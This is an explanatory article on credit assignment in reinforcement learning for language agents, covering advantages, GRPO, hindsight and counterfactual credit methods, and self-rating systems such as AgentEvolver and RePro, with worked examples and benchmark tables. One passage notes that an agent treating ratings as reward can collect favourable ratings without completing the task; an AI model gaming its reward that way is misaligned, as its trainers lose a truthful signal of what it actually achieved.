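# Learning value estimates from an agent's own ratings of its past actions

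## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its own ratings?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Many of the agents researchers now train this way are large language models that browse websites, write code or operate other software over dozens of steps. On most of these tasks, the agent receives its only reward at the end, 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

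An agent learns from its own ratings by judging each action it took in an attempt and using those judgements, usually together with the outcome, to estimate how good each action was. It then shifts its behaviour towards the better actions. A model that can read a web page can also read the record of its own attempt, so it can give the training process a rating for each action where the environment gave one number for the whole attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) covers 56 methods, dating from January 2024 to July 2026, for the underlying problem of dividing an outcome among the steps that led to it. Of the 42 methods coded in full, 32 were designed to address the lack of a reliable way to check intermediate steps.

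### Policy, return and value

An agent's policy is the rule, written π(a | s), that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. For a language model, the situation is everything in its context (the instruction, its observations, and its actions so far). An action is one complete reply, which may be hundreds of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

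The return from step t is the total reward from that step to the end of the attempt:

Z_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the return from every step is the outcome.

The same action in the same situation can end well one day and badly the next, so the definitions that matter are averages. The value V(s) is the expected return from situation s if the agent goes on following its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in that situation and follows its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

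Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures what *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney et al., 2019) describes as the benefit of choosing a given action over following the usual policy.

An agent that has to reach an address on time might pick route A or route B with equal probability. Route A arrives on time 90% of the time and route B 50%, so the action values are 0.9 and 0.5. The value of being at the fork is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Subtracting this from the action values gives advantages of +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. The advantages depend on how often the agent picks each route, so estimates of them become outdated as the policy improves. Once training has led the agent to take route A 80% of the time, the value of the fork is 0.82, and the advantages have fallen to +0.08 for A and −0.32 for B.

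The agent has to infer these numbers from trips. Working out how much each action contributed to an outcome is called the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they treat it as the problem of estimating an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They define an assignment as a function that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of influence, and the learning problem is to fit an approximation of that function to data. The action value and the advantage are two such functions, and they can give different results. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a task in which the first move alone decides the result. After the right first move, every later action has an action value of 1, because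 success is certain whatever the agent does, but an advantage of 0, which is closer to what people mean by credit.

### One outcome for thirty steps

Suppose the agent drives each route once and compares the results. In 45% of such comparisons, only the trip on A is on time. In 5%, only the trip on B is, and in the other 50% the two trips end the same way. The agent therefore needs about nine trips on each route before the gap between their on-time rates is twice its standard error.

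If the fork is step 12 of a thirty-step delivery job, and the other steps spoil half of all deliveries whichever road the agent takes, success drops to 45% after A and 25% after B. The agent then needs about 44 attempts per route for the same confidence, though the roads haven't changed. It also has to judge 29 other decisions from the same ones and zeros. Harutyunyan and colleagues add that averaging returns makes poor use of the data, since a trip by route A updates only the estimate for A.

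The crudest remedy is to credit every action with whatever followed it. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* considers a critical action at time 12 whose payoff arrives at time 32. The essay explains that this remedy still works because the undeserved credit and blame eventually cancel, so good actions receive more credit on average. But it makes the estimate much noisier.

Most current training of language agents pays that price. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate values. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one earns a reward. GRPO drops it. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, and the group's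 own average serves as the baseline. Attempt i, with result r_i, gets the advantage

Adv_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token in the attempt receives that same number. In a group of eight with two successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If a successful attempt took thirty steps, all thirty get +1.73, including a wrong turn that the agent later had to undo.

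An agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out that each result then equals the group's mean, so each advantage is zero. If the agent completes a task 2% of the time, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups of eight.

Shared credit suited the problems GRPO was developed for. *DeepSeekMath* limited its outputs to 1,024 tokens. According to Zhang, an agent's attempt takes from 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 tokens or more. A single wrong tool call at turn 3 then gives dozens of correct later actions the same penalty. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) still describes GRPO as a common choice for such tasks, but *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that its signal does not separate the steps that contributed to success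 from those that did not.

Zhang estimates from a scaling argument, not an experiment, that with a hundred turns and a success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times worse than in a single-turn problem. Even so, agents can learn from outcomes alone, with equal credit for every action. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy an item that fits a description. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 14% of tasks with prompting alone and, after GRPO training, on an average of 64% once its results had levelled off. The case for finer credit is therefore that it could make training more efficient and help on long or hard tasks where noise overwhelms the signal.

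### Acting, then looking back

One way to get finer credit is to train a separate model that scores individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* already tried this for mathematics. Self-rating replaces the purpose-built scorer with a language model's general ability to read a record and judge it. The basic loop has five stages:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the training system stores each situation, each action and each response from the environment.
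2. The attempt ends, and the environment or an external check reports the outcome.
3. A rater reads the record and rates each action.
4. The training code combines ratings and outcome into an estimate of each action's value or advantage.
5. An update makes actions with positive estimated advantage more probable and the others less so, and the next attempts come from the changed policy.

Ma and colleagues' system, RePro, follows this loop closely. At each turn, the model estimates what percentage of the task it has completed, then picks an action. After the attempt, it reads the whole record and the result and revises its estimate for every step. The change in the revised estimate from one step to the next becomes part of the reward, alongside the outcome. The model learned to do this by first training on successful attempts for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, had written the reflections.

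Rewards, value estimates and ratings are easy to confuse in this loop. A reward is what training maximises. A value estimate is a prediction of return, and it can be wrong. For example, an estimate of 0.6 for route A is off by 0.3. A rating is a judgement about an action or a situation, and it becomes a reward or a value estimate only when the training code uses it as one.

The effect of a mistaken rating depends on whether the agent uses it as a value estimate or as a reward. Suppose a rater undervalues route A. If the rating is a value estimate, the agent chooses route B more often for a while, but its goal is still to arrive on time, and further trips can expose the error. If the rating is a reward, favourable ratings are part of the agent's goal, and it can collect them without arriving.

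Not every rating predicts return. Halfway along route A, the agent has covered 50% of the distance and has about a 90% chance of arriving on time, so a progress rating of 50% and a value of 0.9 are both correct. Zhang similarly complains that papers use the word "credit" for predictive value, for the plausibility of a step and for its causal contribution. An agent prompted to say how useful a step was could be reporting any of these.

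### Where the designs differ

Systems that fit the loop differ in the form of the rating, who produces it, and whether the rater knows how the attempt ended.

The simplest form of rating is a label. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a framework for training agents that call software tools in attempts of up to thirty steps, the rater labels each step GOOD or BAD, and the code converts the labels to +1 and −1. These labels don't show how good or bad a step was, so the designers don't have to make a 7 out of 10 mean the same thing on every task. RePro's percentages carry more information, as long as the model uses the scale consistently.

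An agent can also rate a whole attempt instead of a single step. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates what fraction of a task's subtasks it completed. If that fraction exceeds the best average success rate that earlier groups achieved on the task, the difference becomes a bonus applied equally to every step. The bonus distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the agent can still learn when a whole group fails. But because every step receives the same bonus, it doesn't help evaluate step 12 individually.

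A rating can also be implicit. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model reads what happened after a given step and writes a comment on it. The code adds the comment to the acting model's prompt, returns the model to the same situation and checks whether the probability of each action has gone up or down, and this change serves as the rating. Harutyunyan and colleagues make a similar comparison in their theory, between the policy and the hindsight distribution, which is the probability that the agent chose an action given the situation and what happened afterwards.

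The rater is not always the agent itself. *AgentEvolver* calls its procedure self-attributing, but Qwen-Max provides the labels, while the model that learns is a Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning*, the comments can come from any language model, but the probabilities have to come from the agent. RePro uses the acting model throughout, once its warm-up is over. The method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also uses the acting model and no external ones, though the paper acknowledges that a small model's limited reasoning may make its credit imprecise. Using the agent as its own rater removes the need for a second model but risks self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action more favourably when it appears as one's own.

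A retrospective rating is made by a rater who sees the outcome, while an online rating is made by the agent as it acts. *RetroAgent* has two variants that illustrate a finer distinction. In both, the model reviews a finished attempt, but one variant tells it whether the attempt succeeded, and the other trains it to predict this.

Knowing the result helps a rater trace what went wrong, but it can also lead the rater to judge an action by its result alone. *AgentEvolver* tells its rater to count a step in a failed attempt as GOOD only if the step actively corrected or mitigated an error. An agent that sensibly takes route A and meets the traffic jam that occurs one time in ten has corrected no error, so on a literal reading its choice is rated BAD, although the choice's advantage is +0.2.

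Agents can perform worse when they rate their progress without knowing the outcome. Before building RePro, Ma and colleagues had agents on WebShop assess their progress before each action. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. They then gave the agents examples of finished attempts that the same model had annotated after seeing the result, and success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Part of that gain came from the examples themselves, since success was 57.8% and 45.3% when the same attempts had random percentages and invented rationales. The content of the hindsight annotations therefore added about two percentage points for each model, less than the 3.9 and 6.5 points lost when the agents rated themselves mid-task without examples.

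## What can looking back reveal that the outcome alone does not?

Knowing only that the delivery agent arrived on time helps us guess which road it took. Of 100 trips from the fork, 45 are on-time trips by route A and 25 are on-time trips by route B. Arriving on time therefore raises the probability that the agent chose A from 0.5 to 45/70, or 0.643, and arriving late lowers it to 5/30, or 0.167. The updated probabilities are values of the hindsight distribution, written h(a | s, z) when the later information is the return z. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that the shift from the policy's probability to the hindsight probability is enough to recover both action values and advantages.

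### Two identities from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule links the two probabilities:

h(a | s, z) / π(a | s) = P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

The left side is the factor by which knowing the outcome changes the probability of the action, and the right side is the factor by which knowing the action changes the probability of the outcome. For route A and an on-time arrival, 0.643/0.5 and 0.9/0.7 both equal 1.286. A ratio of 1 means the choice made no difference to the chance of that outcome.

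By definition, the action value is the sum of z · P(z | s, a) over all possible returns z. Replacing P(z | s, a) with P(z | s) · h/π gives

Q(s, a) = average over all attempts from s of [ Z · h(a | s, Z) / π(a | s) ]

The average now covers every trip from the fork, whichever road the agent took. 70% of trips are on time and late trips contribute nothing, so the action value of A is 0.7 × 0.643/0.5 = 0.9. The same trips give 0.7 × 0.357/0.5 = 0.5 for B. Each on-time trip therefore updates the estimates for both roads.

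The same substitution in reverse turns the value of the situation into an average over only those attempts that took action a. Subtracting it from the action value gives

Adv(s, a) = average over attempts that took a of [ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) · Z ]

For A this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5/0.643) = 0.2, and for B it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5/0.357) = −0.2. The agent doesn't need a separate estimate of the fork's value. Only the average credit over a road's trips equals its advantage, so the credit for a single trip can look odd. An on-time trip by A gets +0.22, an on-time trip by B gets −0.4, and a late trip gets 0 on either road.

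The advantage formula also requires that the action can produce every return that occurs. If route B never got the agent there on time, every trip on B would have a return of 0, and the formula would give B an advantage of 0 instead of the correct −0.45.

Neither identity adds information. If the agent estimates h by counting its own trips, the all-attempts formula reduces to the number of on-time trips by A divided by the number of trips by A, which is the ordinary average. To improve on that average, the agent has to estimate h using other information, such as similar choices in other situations or events between the action and the end.

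Harutyunyan and colleagues train a classifier to guess which action the agent took, given the situation and either the return or a situation the agent reached later. They expect this to be easier than modelling the whole environment, because there are usually fewer actions than situations. When the classifier uses a later situation, each reward has its own ratio h/π and enters the advantage with weight h/π − 1. If the agent collects tips on a later errand and the tips don't depend on which road it took, the ratio is 1 and the tips drop out of the comparison, however much they vary.

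The experiments use small artificial tasks, with 100 runs of each. In one, the first choice alone decides whether the attempt ends in a reward or a penalty, and random rewards arrive in between. The version that conditions on later situations performed best despite this noise. The version that conditions on the return did about as well as ordinary training, because its classifier had to learn the noise too. In another task, each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state, and the two states give similar, noisy rewards. Both versions beat ordinary training there. When the experimenters hid which state the agent had reached, only the version that conditions on the return still beat ordinary training.

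A classifier over actions is impractical when an action can be any passage of text. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* takes the probabilities from the acting model itself, while *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does not estimate h. It covers tasks that end in success or failure and in which each action leads to exactly one next situation. For such tasks, the ratio h/π is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it, or 0.9/0.7 for route A. The code merges identical situations across a group of attempts into one graph and works backwards from the endings to estimate the chance of success from each situation. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of that chance, which would be +0.25 for A and −0.34 for B. The code standardises these credits among the actions taken from the same situation, then adds them to the GRPO advantage.

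On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agent plays through text, this method raised the success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO and by up to 4.7 points over the best competing step-level method. Its gains come from pooling outcomes across attempts that passed through the same situation, without any model reading the finished attempts. A self-rating system therefore has to beat this kind of pooling, not just GRPO, to show that its ratings add something.

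### When luck looks like skill

Zhu and colleagues' derivation no longer holds if what follows an action depends on chance. If route A happens to lead into the traffic jam, the low chance of success from there counts against the decision to take A, even though that decision was still right.

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) separates the two by treating the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second agent. The return then splits into the value at the start, the advantage of the agent's choice and a remainder due to chance:

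| Trip | Return | Value at the fork | Choice | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on time | 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| A, late | 0 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| B, on time | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| B, late | 0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The agent's choice of road contributes the same amount however the trip ends. A rater who praises the choice of B because the package arrived on time is crediting the agent's skill with 0.5 that came from luck. People are prone to the same error, known as outcome bias. Zhang cautions that language models reviewing their own attempts can't separate luck from causal contribution just by knowing the outcome.

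Hindsight also fails when the later information doesn't show which action the agent chose. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a test in which an agent takes 100 steps and its first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin flip does. Both branches end in the same observation, so a classifier that sees only the ending can't identify which one the agent picked. Harutyunyan and colleagues' method failed this test even with no noise added to the rewards.

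### Later information that keeps the comparison fair

Training compares each return with a comparison level, such as the value of the situation or the group baseline. One way to remove luck is to adjust that level for circumstances learned afterwards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is new in town and plays a poor game of soccer with strangers. Her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and wins them the match. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did, because she had expected about a 50% chance of winning. But a team with a player as strong as Megan was likely to win, so the win is only weak evidence that Alice played well. The comparison level can take Megan's strength into account because Alice's play did not cause it.

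City-wide traffic could play Megan's part in the route example. Say that it is light on half of all days and heavy on the others, and that the agent can't tell which when it reaches the fork:

| Traffic | On time by A | On time by B | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Heavy | 80% | 10% | 0.45 |

An on-time trip by B on a light day now gets a credit of 1 − 0.95 = +0.05, instead of the +0.3 it would get when compared with 0.7. An on-time trip by A in heavy traffic gets +0.55. Averaged over all days, the advantages are still +0.2 and −0.2, but the mean squared credit falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, so the agent needs fewer trips to learn the difference.

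This works only because the traffic does not depend on the agent's choice. Policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, moves the policy's parameters along the average of

∇log π(a | s) · (Z − b)

Here ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more probable, and b is the comparison level. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged if the term containing b averages to zero. Let b depend on the situation and on some later information Φ. If Φ is independent of the action, given the situation, the average for that situation splits into two factors:

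E[∇log π(a | s) · b(s, Φ)] = E[b(s, Φ)] · Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)

Since π · ∇log π equals ∇π, the sum on the right is the gradient of the total probability of all actions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is 0 and the term vanishes. If Φ depends on the action, the split is not valid. The comparison level can then be higher after some actions than others, and subtracting it removes part of the difference that training is meant to detect.

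In the extreme case, the comparison level is the outcome itself, so every trip earns Z − Z = 0 and the agent learns nothing. The same problem arises less obviously if the comparison level takes account of the street from which the agent reached the address. That street reveals which road the agent took, so the level becomes 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B. Individual trips still earn credit or blame, but the average for each road is zero. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, because the agent behaves as if chance controlled everything.

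A language model that reads the whole record of a finished attempt and estimates how difficult the task was that day may call failed deliveries hard and successful ones easy. A comparison level based on those estimates moves towards the outcome, so the credit shrinks towards zero.

Mesnard and colleagues also prove that information that depends on the action is safe to use if the comparison level is multiplied by π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ). The denominator is the probability of the action once Φ is known, and Φ must not rule out any action the policy could have taken. If Φ is the return, the corrected comparison level is (π/h) · Z. Subtracting this from Z gives (1 − π/h) · Z, which is Harutyunyan and colleagues' advantage formula. The latter method can therefore use the outcome without cancelling the signal, provided h is accurate. The correction can add noise, whereas information that is independent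 of the action never increases the variance of the advantage estimate.

### Learning to separate luck from choice

Mesnard and colleagues' own method, counterfactual credit assignment, learns what to include in Φ. One network summarises the finished attempt. Training rewards the summary for helping to predict the return and penalises it if a second network can use it to predict the action, so the summary should end up describing the agent's luck.

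A test of the method uses a grid world with three rooms. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key for no immediate reward. The second room has ten apples, worth either 1 or 10 each depending on the attempt. A door in the third room gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key. An agent that collects every apple but ignores the key earns 10 or 100, so its forward-looking comparison level is 55. Taking the key and opening the door then appears to be worth +46 when apples are valuable and −44 when they are not, while leaving the key appears to be worth +45 or −45. When the comparison level includes the value of an apple in that attempt, the figures are 1 with the key and 0 without it.

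Counterfactual credit assignment solved this task quickly and consistently. Ordinary actor-critic training, which compares returns with a learned value, needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task perfectly. Harutyunyan and colleagues' methods performed poorly even in this easier version. Mesnard and colleagues suggest this may be because errors in the learned hindsight classifiers directly affected the updates.

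A simpler experiment showed what happens when the independence is imperfect. The agent saw a number and had to choose the matching one, with random noise added to its reward. It also received feedback that mixed the number shown, its choice and the noise. As the noise grew, ordinary training deteriorated sharply, while the new method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, however, the new method's performance dropped, because some information about the action leaked into Φ and the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty for leaks made performance much worse.

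*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains a language model called the Thinker to work with a solver. The Thinker's credit is their joint result minus the solver's result when it works alone. The solver's solo run can serve as a fair baseline because it is drawn independently of what the Thinker has just written.

### Crediting changes in a forecast

An earlier method assigned credit to each step of a finished attempt without estimating which action was probable in hindsight. In *RUDDER* (2019), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues trained a model to predict the return from the sequence of situations and actions. The model makes a prediction at every step, and each step's reward is the change in the prediction. They call this return decomposition. RePro's reward for changes in revised progress estimates has the same form.

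With perfect forecasts, the redistributed reward for a step is its action value minus that of the previous step. Choosing route A raises the forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 and earns +0.2. If the agent then hits the jam and can no longer arrive on time, the next step receives −0.9. Every action available in the jam receives the same −0.9, so it does not affect the choice among them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that such a redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the step rewards still add up to the original return. Poor forecasts slow learning but do not change which policy is best.

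They also point out that important actions can go uncredited. Later situations often record the results of earlier actions, so a model can predict the return from those situations without using the actions that caused it. For instance, if the model's input includes the delivery time, it can predict the return without using the choice of road. To counter this, they give the model the differences between consecutive steps instead of the full situations.

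### Actions the agent never tried

All of these methods redistribute evidence from past attempts. If the agent has always taken route A, its record contains no result for B. In the all-attempts formula, h and π are then both 0 for B, so the ratio is undefined. Zhu and colleagues' step credit is zero in a situation that only one attempt visited, or where every attempt took the same action and reached the same next situation. Only the credit for the whole attempt then remains.

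A language model can still assess B using a map or general knowledge of roads. That assessment may be useful, but it comes from information the model already had. Even when the agent has tried both actions, the record may not show what the other action would have led to on a particular occasion. Mesnard and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin that the player never sees. Under one set of rules, the player wins by guessing the face correctly. Under another, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Each guess wins half the time under both sets of rules, so no record of guesses and results can distinguish the two sets. Yet after a win, the other guess would have lost under the first set and won under the second.

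Mesnard and colleagues argue that an agent can still find the best policy despite such mistakes about individual occasions, because both explanations agree on the average effect of switching guesses. This argument applies only to explanations that fit the observed averages, so it does not cover a model's prediction about a road the agent has never driven, for which there is no observed average. Zhang describes methods in which a language model predicts how an attempt would have gone with one turn replaced, and notes that their scores depend on the chosen replacement and on the model used. Checking the scores requires restoring the earlier situation and running the alternative.

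Li and colleagues do this in simulation. Their program replaces some actions in a recorded attempt with new choices from the policy. It keeps the recorded chance events wherever the situation and action still match and draws new ones elsewhere. An action's credit is its Shapley value, a weighted average of the difference it makes across all combinations of other replaced actions. On the test with the skill and luck branches, several older methods matched or beat this one when rewards had no added noise, but it outperformed all of them when every reward had added noise with a standard deviation of 3. The comparison counted simulated steps as well as real ones, but the method still needs an environment where the program can replay an attempt with different actions.

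## How are stated ratings turned into a training signal?

Many websites and software tools can't be reset to replay an attempt, but a language model can rate the attempt from its record alone. The rating is text, but a training update needs a number for every token the agent produced. The training code therefore has to convert the rating into a number, scale it so it can be added to the outcome reward, and decide which steps receive it.

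### A label for each step

In *AgentEvolver*, the rater receives one prompt containing the task, a numbered list of the actions with the observation that followed each one, and the attempt's overall score. For each step, it writes a short analysis and then the word GOOD or BAD. If the score is positive, the prompt reserves GOOD for steps that contributed to the solution, so a harmless but irrelevant step counts as BAD.

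The code combines each label l_t, counted as +1 or −1, with the attempt's score R:

L_t = (l_t − μ_L) / σ_L

O = (R − μ_R) / σ_R

r_t = α · L_t, with O added at the last step

Adv_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

As in GRPO, μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. For the labels, the code first averages within each attempt, and μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of those averages, so a long attempt counts no more than a short one. Standardising the two signals separately keeps the one with larger raw values from dominating. α sets the weight of the labels, and every token of step t receives Adv_t.

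If a group's attempts have an average label of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and α = 0.1, a GOOD step adds 0.2 to the advantage and a BAD step subtracts 0.3. If two of the group's eight attempts succeed, each success adds 1.73. In a successful ten-step attempt whose only BAD label is at step 4, the advantages are 2.83 for step 3, 2.63 for step 4, 2.93 for step 5 and 1.93 for step 10. Training therefore makes the bad step more probable, and reinforces it more strongly than the good final step. Compared with a GOOD label, the BAD label lowers the advantage of step 4 by 0.5, but it lowers those of steps 1 to 3 by the same amount, because each advantage includes everything that follows. This misplaced blame averages out over many attempts, but it adds noise.

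The labels also have more weight in long attempts. If the labels in a thirty-step attempt average one standard deviation above the group's mean, they add 0.1 × 30 = 3 to the advantage of the first step, which is more than success adds. The implementation notes in *AgentEvolver* mention standardising over individual steps instead, which would reduce the 3 to about 1.2.

The agents trained on tasks that a language model had invented while exploring the environment. Such tasks come without a programmed check, so the overall score was itself a judgement, made by the model Qwen3-235B-A22B after comparing the attempt with a reference solution. Both training signals therefore came from language models. The final tests did use programmed checks. They were AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps through code, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, a test of calling software functions. The table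 gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over eight attempts per task:

| Training signal | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL v3, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL v3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.1 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 41.8 |
| Score only | 33.6 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 60.3 |
| Labels only | 20.2 | 51.3 | 42.5 | 63.4 |
| Both | 38.4 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 64.9 |

Adding labels to the score raised success by an average of 6.3 points for the 7B model and 4.6 points for the 14B model across the two benchmarks. The 14B model also learned faster, reaching 90% of the best result from the score alone in 40 training steps instead of 90 on AppWorld, and in 20 instead of 60 on BFCL v3.

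Training on the labels alone worked better than training on the score alone on BFCL v3 and much worse on AppWorld. The rater's prompt includes the overall score, and the labels pass on some of that information, so this result doesn't show that an agent can learn without outcomes. Qwen-Max wrote the labels, so part of the improvement may come from knowledge that the smaller Qwen2.5 models lack, and the experiment doesn't show what an agent gains from judging itself. The baseline was plain GRPO, not a method that pools outcomes across attempts that pass through the same situation.

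A heavy weight on the labels helped early in training but hurt later. With α = 0.3, the 14B model reached 45% success on AppWorld after 20 steps, against 28% for training on the score alone. By the end it had fallen to 43%, while training on the score alone reached 55% and weights of 0.1 and 0.2 reached about 59%. *AgentEvolver* suggests that the agent trained with α = 0.3 overfitted to the rater's rules of thumb. The way labels accumulate may have contributed, since tripling α raises the 3 in the thirty-step example to 9, against 1.73 for success.

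### Progress estimates revised in hindsight

Ma and colleagues have the agent revise its progress estimates after the attempt. They do this because, in their WebShop pilot, having the agent estimate progress unaided lowered its success, while giving it examples annotated in hindsight raised it. In one case, the agent saw the same pages both times. Without examples, it assumed a colour option was already selected and estimated its progress at 80%. With them, it described the colour as available and estimated 45%.

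The pilot used 256 tasks and two runs per condition, so each success rate has a standard error of two to three points. Both models' success rates moved in the same direction each time, which makes the harm from unaided estimates fairly credible. But the two-point advantage of real hindsight annotations over random ones is smaller than the standard error of either rate.

RePro, the training system that followed, keeps both sets of estimates. Let u_t be the agent's online estimate just before action t, and p_t its revised estimate for the same moment, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides the environment's own reward, an attempt of T steps earns:

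- for progress, 0.1 · (p_{t+1} − p_t) at every step but the last
- for agreement at each step, (0.2 / T) · (1 − |p_t − u_t|)
- for agreement over the whole attempt, 0.3 times the correlation between the two sequences
- for format, +0.1 if the revised estimates are readable and −0.1 if not
- for the endpoints, −0.2 · u_1, and after a success of more than one step also −0.2 · |1 − u_T|

In an example from the revision prompt, an agent buys a wireless mouse in four steps, with online estimates of 10%, 35%, 70% and 90%. If the model revised these to 0%, 40%, 70% and 100%, the attempt would earn 0.10 for progress, 0.19 + 0.30 for agreement and 0.10 for format, and lose 0.04 at the endpoints. The progress rewards add up to 0.1 times the difference between the last and first revised estimates, so their total can't exceed 0.1. The agreement reward can reach 0.5, so most of the rating-based reward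 is for predicting, during the task, the estimates the model will give afterwards.

All these amounts are small compared with the reward for the outcome, since the analysis of WebShop counts an attempt as successful only if its final reward is at least 9. They matter most when all attempts in a group end the same way, because only the ratings then distinguish the attempts.

The code converts the rewards into advantages with GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), an extension of GRPO. GiGPO compares each attempt's total reward with the group's average, and compares the discounted reward from each step onwards with that of other actions taken after the same observation. It adds the two results and applies the sum to every token of the reply, including the reasoning, the progress estimate and the action. So when an attempt earns more because its estimates agreed, training also reinforces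 its actions, even if they were no better.

The best success rates on WebShop, in per cent, were:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.4 | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| GiGPO | 68.0 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| GiGPO, with online estimates in the prompt | 73.4 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| The same, with online estimates as step rewards | 75.0 | 76.6 | 75.4 |
| Warm-up, then GiGPO | 75.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| RePro | 81.6 | 83.6 | 84.4 |

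Ma and colleagues measure their gains against GiGPO with online estimates in the prompt. Averaged over late checkpoints, RePro's advantage is 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 points for the three model sizes. But RePro's agents had also gone through the warm-up, whose successful attempts came from agents already trained with GiGPO. Giving both agents the warm-up, then training one with ordinary GiGPO and the other with RePro, isolates the effect of the ratings. At 1.5B, the agents scored 75.0% and 81.6% respectively, so the ratings added 6.6 points. They added 4.7 points at each of the larger sizes. At 3B, this 4.7-point gain is less than half of the 11.7-point difference between the best checkpoints with and without the whole RePro procedure.

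These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run on 256 test tasks, and each has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A gain at all three sizes is better evidence than a gain at any one size. For the 1.5B model, runs with three random seeds gave 76.2% for RePro and 65.8% for GiGPO with online estimates, but those runs don't cover the comparison with warm-up alone.

The smaller models needed the warm-up, and their training became unstable without it. The 7B model did not need it and reached 80.1% without it, only 1.2 points above GiGPO with online estimates in the prompt. The ratings helped the 7B model more after the warm-up than before it.

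It is less clear which part of the reward produced the gain, because no ablation removes the progress reward while keeping the agreement rewards, or the reverse. The ratings suggest that the progress reward may do little to pick out decisive steps. For successful attempts by the 3B and 7B models, a straight line from start to end accounts for about 95% of the variation in the revised estimates. The instructions encourage this, since they specify a value near 0 at the first step, a value near 100 at the end of a success, and generally no decreases in between. The closer the estimates are to a straight line, the more equal the rises between steps, and so the more equal the credit each step receives.

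Failed attempts leave more room for estimates to differ between steps. The revised estimates fell by more than ten points at some step in 31% of the 3B model's failures and 20% of the 7B model's. A fall can mark the point where an attempt went wrong, if the model detects the mistake. But in one WebShop case, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt it had to buy and rated its progress at 100%.

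On ALFWorld, RePro raised the average success rate of a 1.5B model from 78.5% to 96.0%, and of a 7B model from 91.4% to 97.5%. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, it raised a 4B model's success rate from 74.1% to 81.6%. But the 7B model did equally well on ALFWorld (97.8%) when training only penalised badly formatted estimates, so the content of the ratings made no visible difference there.

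Ma and colleagues also tried the simplest conversion, using each online estimate as the reward for its step. Compared with asking for the estimates without using them in the reward, this changed the best WebShop results by +1.6, +4.7 and −3.5 points. On ALFWorld, the 1.5B model lost 13.3 points and the 7B model gained 3.5. On Sokoban, the 4B model gained 3.1.

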